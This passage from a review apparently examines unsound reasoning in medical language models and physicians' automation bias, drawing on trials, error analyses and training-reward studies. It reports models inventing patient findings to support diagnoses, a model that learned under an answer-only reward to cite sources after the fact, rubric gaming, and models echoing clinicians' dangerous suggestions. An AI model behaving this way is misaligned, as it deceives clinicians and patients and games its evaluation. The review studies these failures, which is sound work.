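The judge also scored the chains of thought on R-IDEA, a ten-point scale for documented reasoning. It gave 91% of them at least six points, the threshold for high quality, although the 32 models' average accuracy was 56%. Models with higher reasoning scores still tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.56).

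Other studies show an even wider gap between reasoning and answer scores. *ClinicalMC* (Hou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on about 7,000 patient records that run from admission to discharge. A model judge scored whether the stated basis for a diagnosis was coherent and supported by the evidence. On the Chinese records, GPT-5-mini scored 84 out of 100 for the basis of its first diagnosis but had an F1 score of 12 for the diagnosis itself.

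The two scores can differ so much because the judge assessed whether the evidence supported the model's diagnosis, even if that diagnosis was wrong. The 84 is therefore not the share of reasoning that was sound. Differences in disease names may also have lowered the F1, though the researchers used a list of synonyms to limit this. *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of second opinions from several simulated specialists, shows a similar pattern. In one set of results, free-form conclusions averaged 2.66 for coherence of reasoning but only 1.23 for the clinical conclusion.

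*VeriDx* (2026) reports that leading models did well when they received all the clinical information at once, but that their intermediate reasoning became markedly worse when the information arrived in stages, even though each stage contained enough for a sound judgement. Many models still reached an acceptable final result, so checking only the last answer would have missed the decline.

### Errors in weaker and stronger models

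Stronger models make fewer errors, but some kinds of error decline faster than others. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* shows this best because it classified the mistakes of seven models of very different strength. The researchers took 67 cases from printed Chinese casebooks and excluded any they could find online, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training. Each model answered every case four times, giving several possible diagnoses and naming the most likely one. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if none of its diagnoses was correct or a useful lead.

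Two physicians then assigned each wrong answer to one main cause. Missing knowledge accounted for 32% of the wrong answers from Gemini 1.0 Pro, 19% of those from GPT-3.5, 4% of those from GPT-4o, and none of those from Claude 3 Opus or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers came from misreading a clue.

These percentages are shares of wrong answers, and the stronger models had far fewer wrong answers, so a higher percentage doesn't mean that a stronger model misread clues more often. The next table converts the published percentages into shares of all answers. For the two weakest models, the last column gives the highest value the published figures allow.

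| Who answered | Wrong answers | Missing knowledge | Ignored clue | Misread clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77% | 15% | 43% | at most 19% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 69% | 22% | 38% | at most 9% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 1% | 26% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 34% | 0% | 19% | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24% | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Five gastroenterologists | 67% | 43% | 7% | 10% |

Missing knowledge almost disappeared in the stronger models, and ignored clues became much less common. Misread clues, the cause closest to a false symptom–condition link, did not clearly decline. They spoiled 13% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, which may be a higher share than for Gemini 1.0 Pro.

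The causes overlap, though. If a model states that fibrosis does not cause clubbing, a physician could label the error as a misread clue or as missing knowledge. The physician may be quicker to choose missing knowledge if the model seems to lack knowledge in general.

The researchers checked right answers for only one fault, invented information. Four physicians compared all 1,876 responses with the case records and found made-up symptoms, tests or other details in 37% of them. The rate was 21% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 63% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Models often added these details to support a diagnosis. For nearly every model, responses with invented details were no more likely to be wrong than those without them, so many right answers must have rested partly on findings the patient did not have.

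Braitsch and colleagues found inventions to be much rarer. Their models were newer, which probably explains part of the difference. But in one study physicians compared every response with the record, while the other used a model to read the responses, and it may have missed some inventions.

By late 2025, models had improved so much on examinations that few wrong answers remained to classify. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* tested GPT-5.2 on 193 official sample questions from an examination that British doctors take early in their training in internal medicine, asking each question three times in quick mode and three times in thinking mode. The quick mode answered 94.8% correctly and the thinking mode 97.2%.

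Two reviewers, who did not know which mode had produced each answer, looked for the point where each wrong explanation departed from correct reasoning. In the quick mode, the most common fault was misreading or contradicting the question, which occurred in nine of 30 wrong answers. In the thinking mode, it occurred in three of 16. A flawed chain of reasoning also occurred in three of the thinking mode's wrong answers, but in only one of the quick mode's. In one of these cases, the thinking mode produced the correct explanation of how a drug disturbs the body's salts, rejected it as "too trivial" and gave a wrong one. These counts are far too small to show that longer reasoning causes such errors.

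The two modes differed more clearly in consistency. The quick mode erred at least once on 12 questions and the thinking mode on 11, so longer reasoning hardly reduced the number of questions with an error. But on those questions, the quick mode was wrong in 30 of 36 attempts and the thinking mode in 16 of 33. Asking again would have exposed the thinking mode's errors more often, because the quick mode tended to repeat its errors.

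Nobody checked the explanations of the 1,112 correct answers. If only 4% of them contained a false reason, there would be about as many flawed explanations of correct answers as there were wrong answers. Trainees who revise with the model read mostly explanations of correct answers, so they would most want to know how often those explanations contain a false reason.

### Common and rare diseases

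*Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* compares how four language models diagnose a common disease, COPD, and a rare one, relapsing polychondritis, an autoimmune disease that attacks cartilage and can affect several organs. The researchers gave 28 published cases of each disease to DeepSeek-V3, Doubao 1.5, Kimi K1.5 and Leftdoctor GPT 3.5, a model built for healthcare. Each model first proposed three diagnoses from the patient's history, then gave a final diagnosis after seeing the test results.

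The final diagnosis was right in 100 of 112 attempts for COPD and 57 of 112 for relapsing polychondritis. Two researchers sorted the reasoning errors behind the wrong diagnoses into five classes, and one diagnosis could have several errors. The class closest to a false link between a symptom and a condition is "incorrect attribution", in which the model identified a finding but misinterpreted it or assigned it to the wrong cause.

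| | COPD | Relapsing polychondritis |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnoses | 112 | 112 |
| Wrong final diagnoses | 12 | 55 |
| Errors found in their reasoning | 12 | 61 |
| Incorrect attributions | 2 | 9 |
| As a share of errors | 17% | 15% |
| As a share of all final diagnoses | 2% | 8% |

Incorrect attribution made up about the same share of errors in both diseases, but its share of all diagnoses was more than four times as high in the rare one. The share of all diagnoses is more useful to a doctor who does not know whether a model's answer is right.

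Even so, the main problems with the rare disease were errors other than false attribution. The models neglected negative evidence 21 times and failed to recognise a specific feature 14 times. In another nine cases, they noticed clues to the rare disease but still preferred a common one. This last error has a similar effect to a false link, because the model gave the clue too little weight, but a doctor who checked each statement about the clue could find them all true.

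Here too, the weaker models made most of the incorrect attributions. Kimi and Leftdoctor GPT, which diagnosed only about a quarter of the polychondritis cases correctly, made seven of the nine, and DeepSeek and Doubao, which diagnosed more than 70% correctly, made one each. Their advantage was much smaller with COPD, where every model did well, so a test made up of common diseases would have hidden most of the difference between the models.

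The study supports the view that rarity makes unsound reasoning more likely, but it covers only two diseases, which is too few to establish this. Relapsing polychondritis is rarer than COPD, but it is also harder because its signs are spread over several organs, while COPD mainly affects the lungs. The number of clues also matters, since GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell sharply when Ajmal M. and colleagues removed clues from reports of the same rare diseases. It might be more useful for a doctor to ask how typical the patient's case is than how rare the suspected disease is.

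### Hospital notes, treatment decisions and patients' questions

Examination questions and published cases are tidier than the notes doctors write at work. Yang and colleagues collected records across 14 specialties from ten Chinese hospitals and had seven systems diagnose 47 patients from their admission notes. The systems were two DeepSeek models and several OpenAI models, some accessed through Microsoft's Copilot. For each specialty, two physicians graded the answers without knowing which system had written them.

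Each system got between 45 and 64% of its diagnoses fully correct. At most three of 47 were completely wrong for any system, and the physicians traced all of these to a faulty inference rather than an invented or incorrectly copied fact. In one case, the model diagnosed an ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the womb. The patient actually had a missed abortion, a pregnancy that has ended without the womb expelling it.

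Unsound inference is very rare in this study if only these failures count, but fairly common if conclusions that go too far in the right direction are included. The physicians marked another 136 diagnoses as partly correct, and 44 of those (13% of all 329 diagnoses) were "overdiagnoses", which went further than the evidence supported. For example, the notes supported a benign ovarian tumour, and the model specified a teratoma, which is one type of benign tumour.

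Treatment decisions seem harder than diagnosis, though the evidence is thin. Ismail and colleagues had clinicians write five cases in which the evidence conflicts or resources are scarce, with 184 criteria for a good answer. Each model answered once, without search or other tools. The answers met all the style criteria and seven of the eight criteria for following instructions, but only 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 42% (Claude Opus 4.7) of the 123 reasoning criteria.

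One patient had come to hospital with heart failure. Her level of BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain, had since fallen from 1,240 to 680. All three models kept the admission diagnosis, and none used the fall as evidence against continuing fluid overload. A reader who checked only the stated links in the reasoning would not find this missing one.

In another case, the models relied on a link that was true but too strong. A woman with asthma, pregnant with twins, had pre-eclampsia, and the models had to decide whether to give her labetalol, a blood pressure drug that can narrow the airways. They ruled it out because of the asthma. The clinicians wanted them to ask how severe the asthma was and to weigh that risk against the danger of uncontrolled blood pressure. Ismail and colleagues support this with a study in which 18.5% of women with both conditions received the drug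 intravenously. But about four in five did not, so a different grader might have accepted the models' caution.

Of the 108 criteria that the clinicians had rated critical, 55 were met by no model, and 33 of those 55 came from the pregnancy case. Without that case, the share that every model missed falls from 51% to 31%. The results show that models can write a well-organised plan that lacks the decisive inference, but they come from five cases chosen for their difficulty, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary practice.

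Comparing tasks within one study is safer than comparing them between studies. Braitsch and colleagues tested 32 models, which averaged 67% for diagnoses, 59% for treatment plans and 44% for lists of alternative diagnoses. Every model did worst on the alternatives. The researchers warn that experts agree less about which alternatives belong on a list, so some of the gap may come from the scoring. The gap still fits the cases in this section, where models were better at naming a likely disease than at weighing it against the alternatives.

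The newest results on patients' own questions come from *TeleMedBench* (2026), which simulates online consultations. To pass a case, a model had to succeed in its clinical decisions, the quality of the consultation and its use of tools. GPT-6-Astra had the best overall result but passed only 23.4% of cases when it could see the patients' images. No model passed the clinical part in more than 43.2% of cases. A model can fail that part without any false link in its reasoning, for example by choosing the wrong next step, so these rates don't measure how often reasoning is unsound.

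### Physicians on the same scale

A 13% error rate could seem alarming or reassuring, depending on whether physicians make the same error in 1% of cases or 30%. Few studies make this comparison, because they seldom grade physicians' reasoning in addition to their answers.

The gastrointestinal cases offer the closest comparison with physicians. Twenty-two gastroenterologists, with a median of 18.5 years of experience, answered the same cases as the models and could use search engines, textbooks and colleagues. Five of them later classified their own 224 wrong answers. They had misread a clue in about 10% of all their answers, compared with 7 to 13% for the three strongest models (see the earlier table). They ignored clues less often than those models but lacked the necessary knowledge far more often.

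On these figures, the strong models of 2024 misread clues about as often as specialists did, but the comparison has weaknesses. The five physicians judged themselves after seeing the correct diagnoses, and people may more readily admit not knowing a rare disease than misunderstanding a finding. The physicians also named an average of 1.4 diagnoses per case, while the models named four to six, which gave the models more chances to include a correct one. Like most of these studies, this one did not measure how often physicians reached the right diagnosis for a wrong reason.

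The human comparison in Hou and colleagues is weaker still, because it consists of one medical student who answered 100 sampled cases. On the English records, the student and GPT-5-mini scored nearly the same for the basis of the first diagnosis (85 and 83), but the student scored much higher for the diagnosis itself (89 and 32). Their reasoning is unlikely to have been equally sound. The judge probably rewarded a well-presented argument regardless of the diagnosis it supported.

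Physicians can also score lower than models just because they write less down, as may have happened on R-IDEA. In a fair comparison, physicians would explain their answers at similar length to the models, and graders would not know which explanations came from a model.

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) gave physicians, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same 150 primary care cases. It mainly measured whether the diagnosis matched the reference and how good the proposed tests and first treatment were. This comparison of performance is fairer than most, but it cannot show whether the physicians or the models had better reasons for their answers.

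### Which models the evidence covers

The most recent models whose reasoning clinicians graded in these studies are GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the clinicians graded it on only five cases. The larger human reviews cover GPT-4, GPT-4V, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models of that generation. None of the reasoning error rates above applies to Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

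Results for models released in the second half of 2026 mostly concern final answers rather than reasoning. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) asked 16 models questions about patient records, including some that the record could not settle. Claude Opus 5 had the best average score, 0.70. It scored 0.76 when the correct answer was "yes", but 0.67 both when the record lacked the necessary information and when it was ambiguous. All 16 models did worse on both of these kinds of question than on those with the answer "yes". This suggests even recent models sometimes draw a conclusion when the evidence doesn't support one, although a score for the final answer cannot show what reason they gave.

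If the trend in the gastrointestinal cases has continued, the newest models should rarely lack the relevant knowledge and should overlook fewer clues. There is less reason to assume that they misread fewer clues, because that rate did not clearly fall between the weaker and stronger models. The table's only rates of unsound reasoning behind correct answers come from GPT-4V and four small open models. Doctors who use a current commercial model therefore have no measured rate for this error, which accuracy scores are least able to reveal.

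## What wrong explanations do to physicians and patients

An unsound explanation does little harm if the reader notices the fault. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the clinician as the "final filter" for an AI system's output, even though clinicians often have limited insight into how the system reached its conclusion.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or contrary evidence, makes physicians less likely to reject wrong explanations. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and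 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Those suggestions were categories on a rating scale. A language model also produces an argument for its suggestion, and a fluent argument may well strengthen the bias, though the review found no study that tested this directly.

### A trial with planted errors

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026 as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary medical resources. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations,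 and the other half received recommendations with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases.

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts the signals from nerves to muscles. The altered recommendation gave the diagnosis as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. It cited an electromyogram, a test of electrical activity in the muscles, that was not in the information the physicians received.

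Three physicians scored the possible diagnoses in each answer, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group the answer came from.

| Measure | Error-free advice | Advice with planted errors | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

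These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three, the reasoning score on them fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the faulty advice.

Everyone in the trial took the course, so, as Bihorac points out, the trial does not show that the training was useless. It also had no group that worked without a model. GPT-4o's unaltered advice may have helped the first group, and the second group did not get that help in three cases. The 14-point difference may therefore reflect both the harm of bad advice and the loss of good advice.

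Experiments with an unaided baseline suggest that bad AI advice by itself makes health professionals less accurate. Bihorac describes a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 US clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. When they saw systematically biased predictions from an AI system that read chest X-rays, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) cites a simulation with 223 health professionals, whose accuracy also fell below baseline when the AI's recommendation was wrong.

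### Planted errors and natural ones

When a model makes an error on its own, the case that misled it may also be hard for the physician, so she might have got it wrong without any advice. Researchers can rule out that explanation by planting errors and randomly assigning which physicians see them.

The size of the effect is less likely to carry over to ordinary use. Half of the second group's cases contained a serious error, probably a far higher rate than a good model would have with routine patients. Physicians who see errors that often may become suspicious, while those who have just read 50 good answers may stop checking. The trial could therefore understate or overstate the danger.

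A physician could have caught the invented electromyogram by checking the case description, but that check would not have revealed a false link such as MedGemma's. The reported scores also do not show how physicians respond to a right answer based on wrong reasoning.

Two studies of errors in models' own output give some support to the trial's result. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a pilot in which a generative AI tool drafted summaries for 100 hospital admissions. Residents edited a smaller share of the AI's summaries than of those written by physicians, yet attending physicians found more inaccuracies in the AI's drafts. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o. Thirteen per cent of the clinicians detected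 none, and detection was no better when the clinical stakes were higher. Both studies concern errors in general, so they do not show how often clinicians miss a false symptom–condition link.

Physicians' deference also depends on how the advice is presented. In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than the others' (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The case ratings were averages from three other language models, so they would give little warning of an error that those models also make.

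### Does seeing the reasoning help physicians catch errors?

A common argument for explanations is that a physician can inspect the reasoning and reject advice that rests on a mistake. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s image quizzes, typing their answers instead of choosing from a list. Every case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image.

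The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without a model or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's own errors in the output.

| Output | Model's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no model (95% interval) | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
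|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first, 80% for any | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether the explanation was correct. For the list of five, "followed" refers to the first diagnosis on the list.

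Radiologists who saw the reasoning did best, 7.2 points ahead of those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. The last column gives little support for this, because radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when they saw the reasoning and 25 to 31% of the time when they saw almost none.

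The published percentages also show that essentially all of the 7.2-point advantage came from answers that agreed with a correct diagnosis from the model. These made up about 74% of all answers in the reasoning group and 67% in the single-diagnosis group. GPT-4 was right on 16 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it did not, and the radiologists accepted its correct diagnoses somewhat more readily when they came with reasoning. The explanations seem to have made correct diagnoses more persuasive but not to have helped the radiologists detect wrong ones.

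Spitzer and colleagues found that the reasoning group still performed better after they adjusted statistically for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. Greater willingness to accept correct advice would also produce that result. When they compared only cases in which the model was equally right or wrong in all three formats, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect, though this comparison excluded the cases in which the format mattered most.

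The experiment also included cases that accuracy scores miss, where GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its step-by-step explanation was wrong. Radiologists followed the diagnosis 94.0% of the time in these cases, and 90.8% of the time when both the diagnosis and the explanation were right. The percentages imply that eight of the 16 correct diagnoses came with an incorrect explanation, which is a high share, but the sample is very small.

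Radiologists were right to follow a correct diagnosis even when its explanation was wrong, and they may have reached the diagnosis from the scan without relying on the explanation. Nobody asked them whether they had noticed the errors. But if they had used the explanations to decide how much to trust the diagnoses, we would expect them to have followed fewer of those with wrong explanations, and they did not.

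Radiologists followed wrong advice most often when it came as the list of five. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete, which discourages physicians from considering anything else. The comparison with the other formats is rough, because GPT-4 was wrong on four to seven cases depending on the format, and not all the same ones. The researchers also counted a radiologist as following the model whenever her diagnosis matched the model's, even if she would have made the same mistake alone.

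Other kinds of explanation have not reliably helped either. Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians which areas of the X-ray the biased system had used, but this did little to restore their accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more when a suggestion is harder to verify. They may therefore defer more to false links than to invented facts, which are easier to check.

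### What patients and other lay readers notice

Patients are usually less likely than physicians to catch a medical error. Afolabi and colleagues, whose tests with deleted findings and planted hints are described earlier, also had three models write a concise answer to each of 30 posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask doctors medical questions. Five physicians and ten lay readers rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

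| Raters and quality | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Physicians: logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Lay readers: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay readers: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
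| Lay readers: actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |

The physicians judged ChatGPT's answers to be more accurate and less likely to cause harm than the other two models' answers. The lay readers trusted all three about equally, although they found ChatGPT's answers the most actionable and Gemini's the easiest to understand. The physicians rated Gemini's answers lowest for accuracy.

The physicians rated the three models almost equally logical but not equally accurate. Lay readers' trust in ChatGPT's answers seems to have followed logic more than accuracy. It correlated at 0.50 with the physicians' ratings of logic and at only 0.03 with their ratings of accuracy. For Gemini, trust correlated about as strongly with accuracy (0.47) as with logic (0.45), and for Claude it correlated with neither.

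With so few raters and posts, these results are only suggestive. The physicians were mostly residents, and the lay readers were mostly Europeans with an average age of about 25 and some university education. Agreement within each group was moderate. The lay readers did not rate accuracy, so the two groups were answering different questions, and nobody had to act on the advice. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that help from a model may not improve lay users' ability to identify a condition or decide what care to seek, even when the model does well alone.

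Physicians may also be limited in how well they can tell models apart. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 37 physicians rated case analyses by several models. They perceived models with higher medical benchmark scores as more capable, but the gains in perceived capability shrank as scores rose.

### When the physician and the model are both wrong

A physician with some automation bias may still benefit from a model's second opinion if the model tends to be right where she is wrong. Seugling's *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, late 2026) is more pessimistic and argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's accumulate rather than cancel out.

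*Complementary Vulnerabilities* argues that it matters whether the clinician and the model fail on the same cases. In its hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the model is wrong in 6.0%, and both are wrong in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075, or 0.71%, of cases. The audit's 1.5% overlap is about twice that.

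What happens when they work together also depends on whose advice wins:

combined error = shared errors + clinician's own errors × share left uncorrected + model's own errors × share she accepts

Suppose the clinician, after reading the model's advice, corrects 60% of the errors that only she makes and accepts 30% of the errors that only the model makes. With the audit's figures, the combined error rate is 1.5 + 3.2 + 1.8 = 6.5%, which is lower than either rate alone. If she corrects only 20% of her errors, the combined rate is 9.7%, slightly higher than her rate without the model. If both were wrong in 5% of cases instead of 1.5%, with the same individual error rates and the first pattern of deference, the combined rate would be about 7.6%. The model's accuracy alone therefore does not determine whether its advice raises or lowers the clinician's error rate.

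The evidence is mixed on how much the real errors of models and physicians overlap. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a comparison by Zöller and colleagues on 2,133 written cases, in which models' errors resembled one another more than they resembled physicians' errors. That favours using a model as a second reader for a physician. But in screening mammography, lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. Software engineers found a similar problem in the 1980s, when 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

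Models may also learn physicians' mistakes from medical text. Petrova (2025) reports a study in which models making clinical recommendations showed cognitive biases like those of doctors, often more strongly. A physician who neglects base rates would get little help from a model that does the same.

A hospital would struggle to determine whether a model's errors are independent of its clinicians' errors on its own patients. The paper suggests rejecting a tool if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected under independence. At the error rates in its example, a clinician and model with independent errors would pass that test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000 cases.

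The clinician's and the model's diagnoses can also stop being independent once either is given the other's. In a post hoc analysis of 58 cases by Everett and colleagues, the model gave every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered after her, but 3% of the time when it answered first. A clinician may take the repeated list as confirmation of her own diagnoses.

Lopez and colleagues tested how seeing a clinician's reasoning affected the accuracy of eight models, in 21 configurations, on 61 published cases. They told each model to do its own analysis. When the clinician's list of diagnoses lacked the correct one, the models were less likely to include it, by an average of 5.4 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. It was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting showed no drop.

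The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the next steps that expert raters judged potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro at the high setting repeated 11.1%. But when a clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often than they did alone, though some of them may have copied it.

### Physicians who do better with a model

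Several trials show that access to a model can improve physicians' work despite the model's errors. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) reports a randomized trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, in which physicians with access to a language model did better on several patient care tasks than those without it. Those with access also spent more time on each case, which may explain some of the improvement. The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning outperformed those who had no model by 12.2 points, even though one in five of the diagnoses they saw was wrong.

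An earlier trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), gave physicians either GPT-4 with conventional resources or conventional resources alone. According to the summary in NEJM Clinician, the 50 physicians did not reason better with GPT-4, although GPT-4 working alone outperformed them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) suggests that benefits may be larger when physicians receive training or when the model has a defined place in the diagnostic process.

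These results are compatible with the trial by Qazi and colleagues, who planted errors in half of one group's cases. A model that is usually right, by contrast, gives physicians many more chances to correct a mistake than to make a new one. A physician who uses such a model can do better on average and still do worse on the patients for whom the model is wrong.

Adding a physician's judgement to a model's does not always improve the result. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a meta-analysis in which clinicians and models together did not reliably outperform the better of the two. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so some radiologists must have rejected correct advice. Overriding the model more often would have helped only if they had done so when it was wrong.

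All of these trials measure only how physicians do on the case in front of them, so they miss any harm to later patients if a physician remembers a false link from the model's explanation. Spitzer and colleagues observed their radiologists at a single point in time and call for longer studies. To measure that harm, researchers would have to test physicians again, without the model, on patients for whom the false link leads to the wrong diagnosis.

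## Reducing false links in training and in use

Developers can try to prevent false links while they train a model or when it answers a question. Hospitals can organize work so that clinicians are more likely to notice the false links that remain. Most tests of these remedies measure how often the final answer is right, but a remedy can make answers more accurate without improving the reasons given for them, and can even make those reasons worse.

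### Rewarding reasons as well as answers

Training that rewards only correct answers can make explanations less reliable. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to search guidelines, drug references and research abstracts, and to cite a retrieved passage for each claim in its summary of the evidence. They first trained the model to imitate good examples, then compared two rewards.

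| Training | Accuracy | Claims without a supporting citation | Safety of advice (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 50.5 |
| Then a reward for correct answers | 74.6% | 31.8% | 51.3 |
| Then a reward for correct answers with supported claims | 75.1% | 4.7% | 64.5 |

With the first reward, the model seems to have learned to answer from memory and add citations afterwards. Chen and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model that recommends the right heart drug but writes that the drug cut events by 38% in a trial, when the reported figure was 14%. A clinician who believed the larger figure might monitor the patient less closely.

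The second reward works as a gate:

credit for a correct answer = 1 if every claim cites a passage that supports it, otherwise 0

A separate language model estimates whether each passage supports its claim, and smaller rewards encourage strong support and relevant searches. When the researchers removed all the rewards for supported claims, the share of unsupported claims rose to 28.5% but accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, so measuring accuracy alone would have shown almost no difference between the two models.

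The gate clearly improved the explanations, at least in this small model. GPT-5.5 judged the claims, and physicians who checked its verdicts mostly agreed (kappa 0.82). But a claim can match its source and still be wrong for the patient, and the researchers acknowledge their check may miss misleading emphasis or an omitted caveat.

Other methods score each reasoning step separately, often with a process reward model, which is a second model trained for the purpose. It needs examples of good and bad steps to learn from. One cheap way to label them is to have a model continue the reasoning many times from a given step:

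step score = continuations that reach the right answer / all continuations

Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Med-PRM*, object that this penalises sound early steps on hard questions, where later steps often go wrong. It can also reward unsound steps. MedGemma's sentence about fibrosis would probably score well, because a model can wrongly dismiss fibrosis and still choose lung cancer. *C-MIG* (2026) scores a step by how likely it makes the correct answer, which could have the same weakness.

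Yun and colleagues instead had a large model label each step using retrieved medical documents. The model's labels agreed with physicians' labels more closely than outcome-based labels did. A smaller model learned to score steps from these labels, and each chain of thought received the score of its worst step, so a single false link could give the whole chain a low score. Developers can use the scores to choose among several answers or to select reasoning for further training. Average accuracy on seven tests was 73.5%, compared with 71.1% for an earlier system that used outcome-based labels. These main results measure the accuracy of answers, not the number of false links that remained.

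Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, rewarded reasoning steps that met criteria clinicians had helped write. The criteria cover whether the model asks a clear question, finds relevant evidence, appraises it, applies it to the patient and reviews the decision. A model with 4 billion parameters trained this way was 61.2% accurate, compared with 56.5% when only its answers were rewarded. It scored 41 out of 100 for applying evidence to the patient, compared with 23 before this training.

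The reward has to be assigned to the step that earned it. When Zhang and colleagues spread it over the whole attempt, accuracy was only 56.8%, partly because an early search could receive credit or blame for what the model wrote later. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) similarly criticises other medical methods for combining the step scores into one reward for the whole response.

The reasoning scores in *FaithMed* are based on the same criteria that the training rewarded, so the higher scores are weaker evidence of better reasoning than they appear. Mahmoud and colleagues showed that a model can learn to satisfy a rubric while its answers get worse. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that unsupported claims may remain.

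Some process rewards are less closely tied to medical truth. Part of the reward in *MedCEG* (2025) is the share of reference links that appear in the model's reasoning, so that part does not penalise extra false links. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) aims for correct answers supported by correct reasoning, but its process reward scores how well the main model calls on specialised sub-agents.

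### How well step checkers find errors

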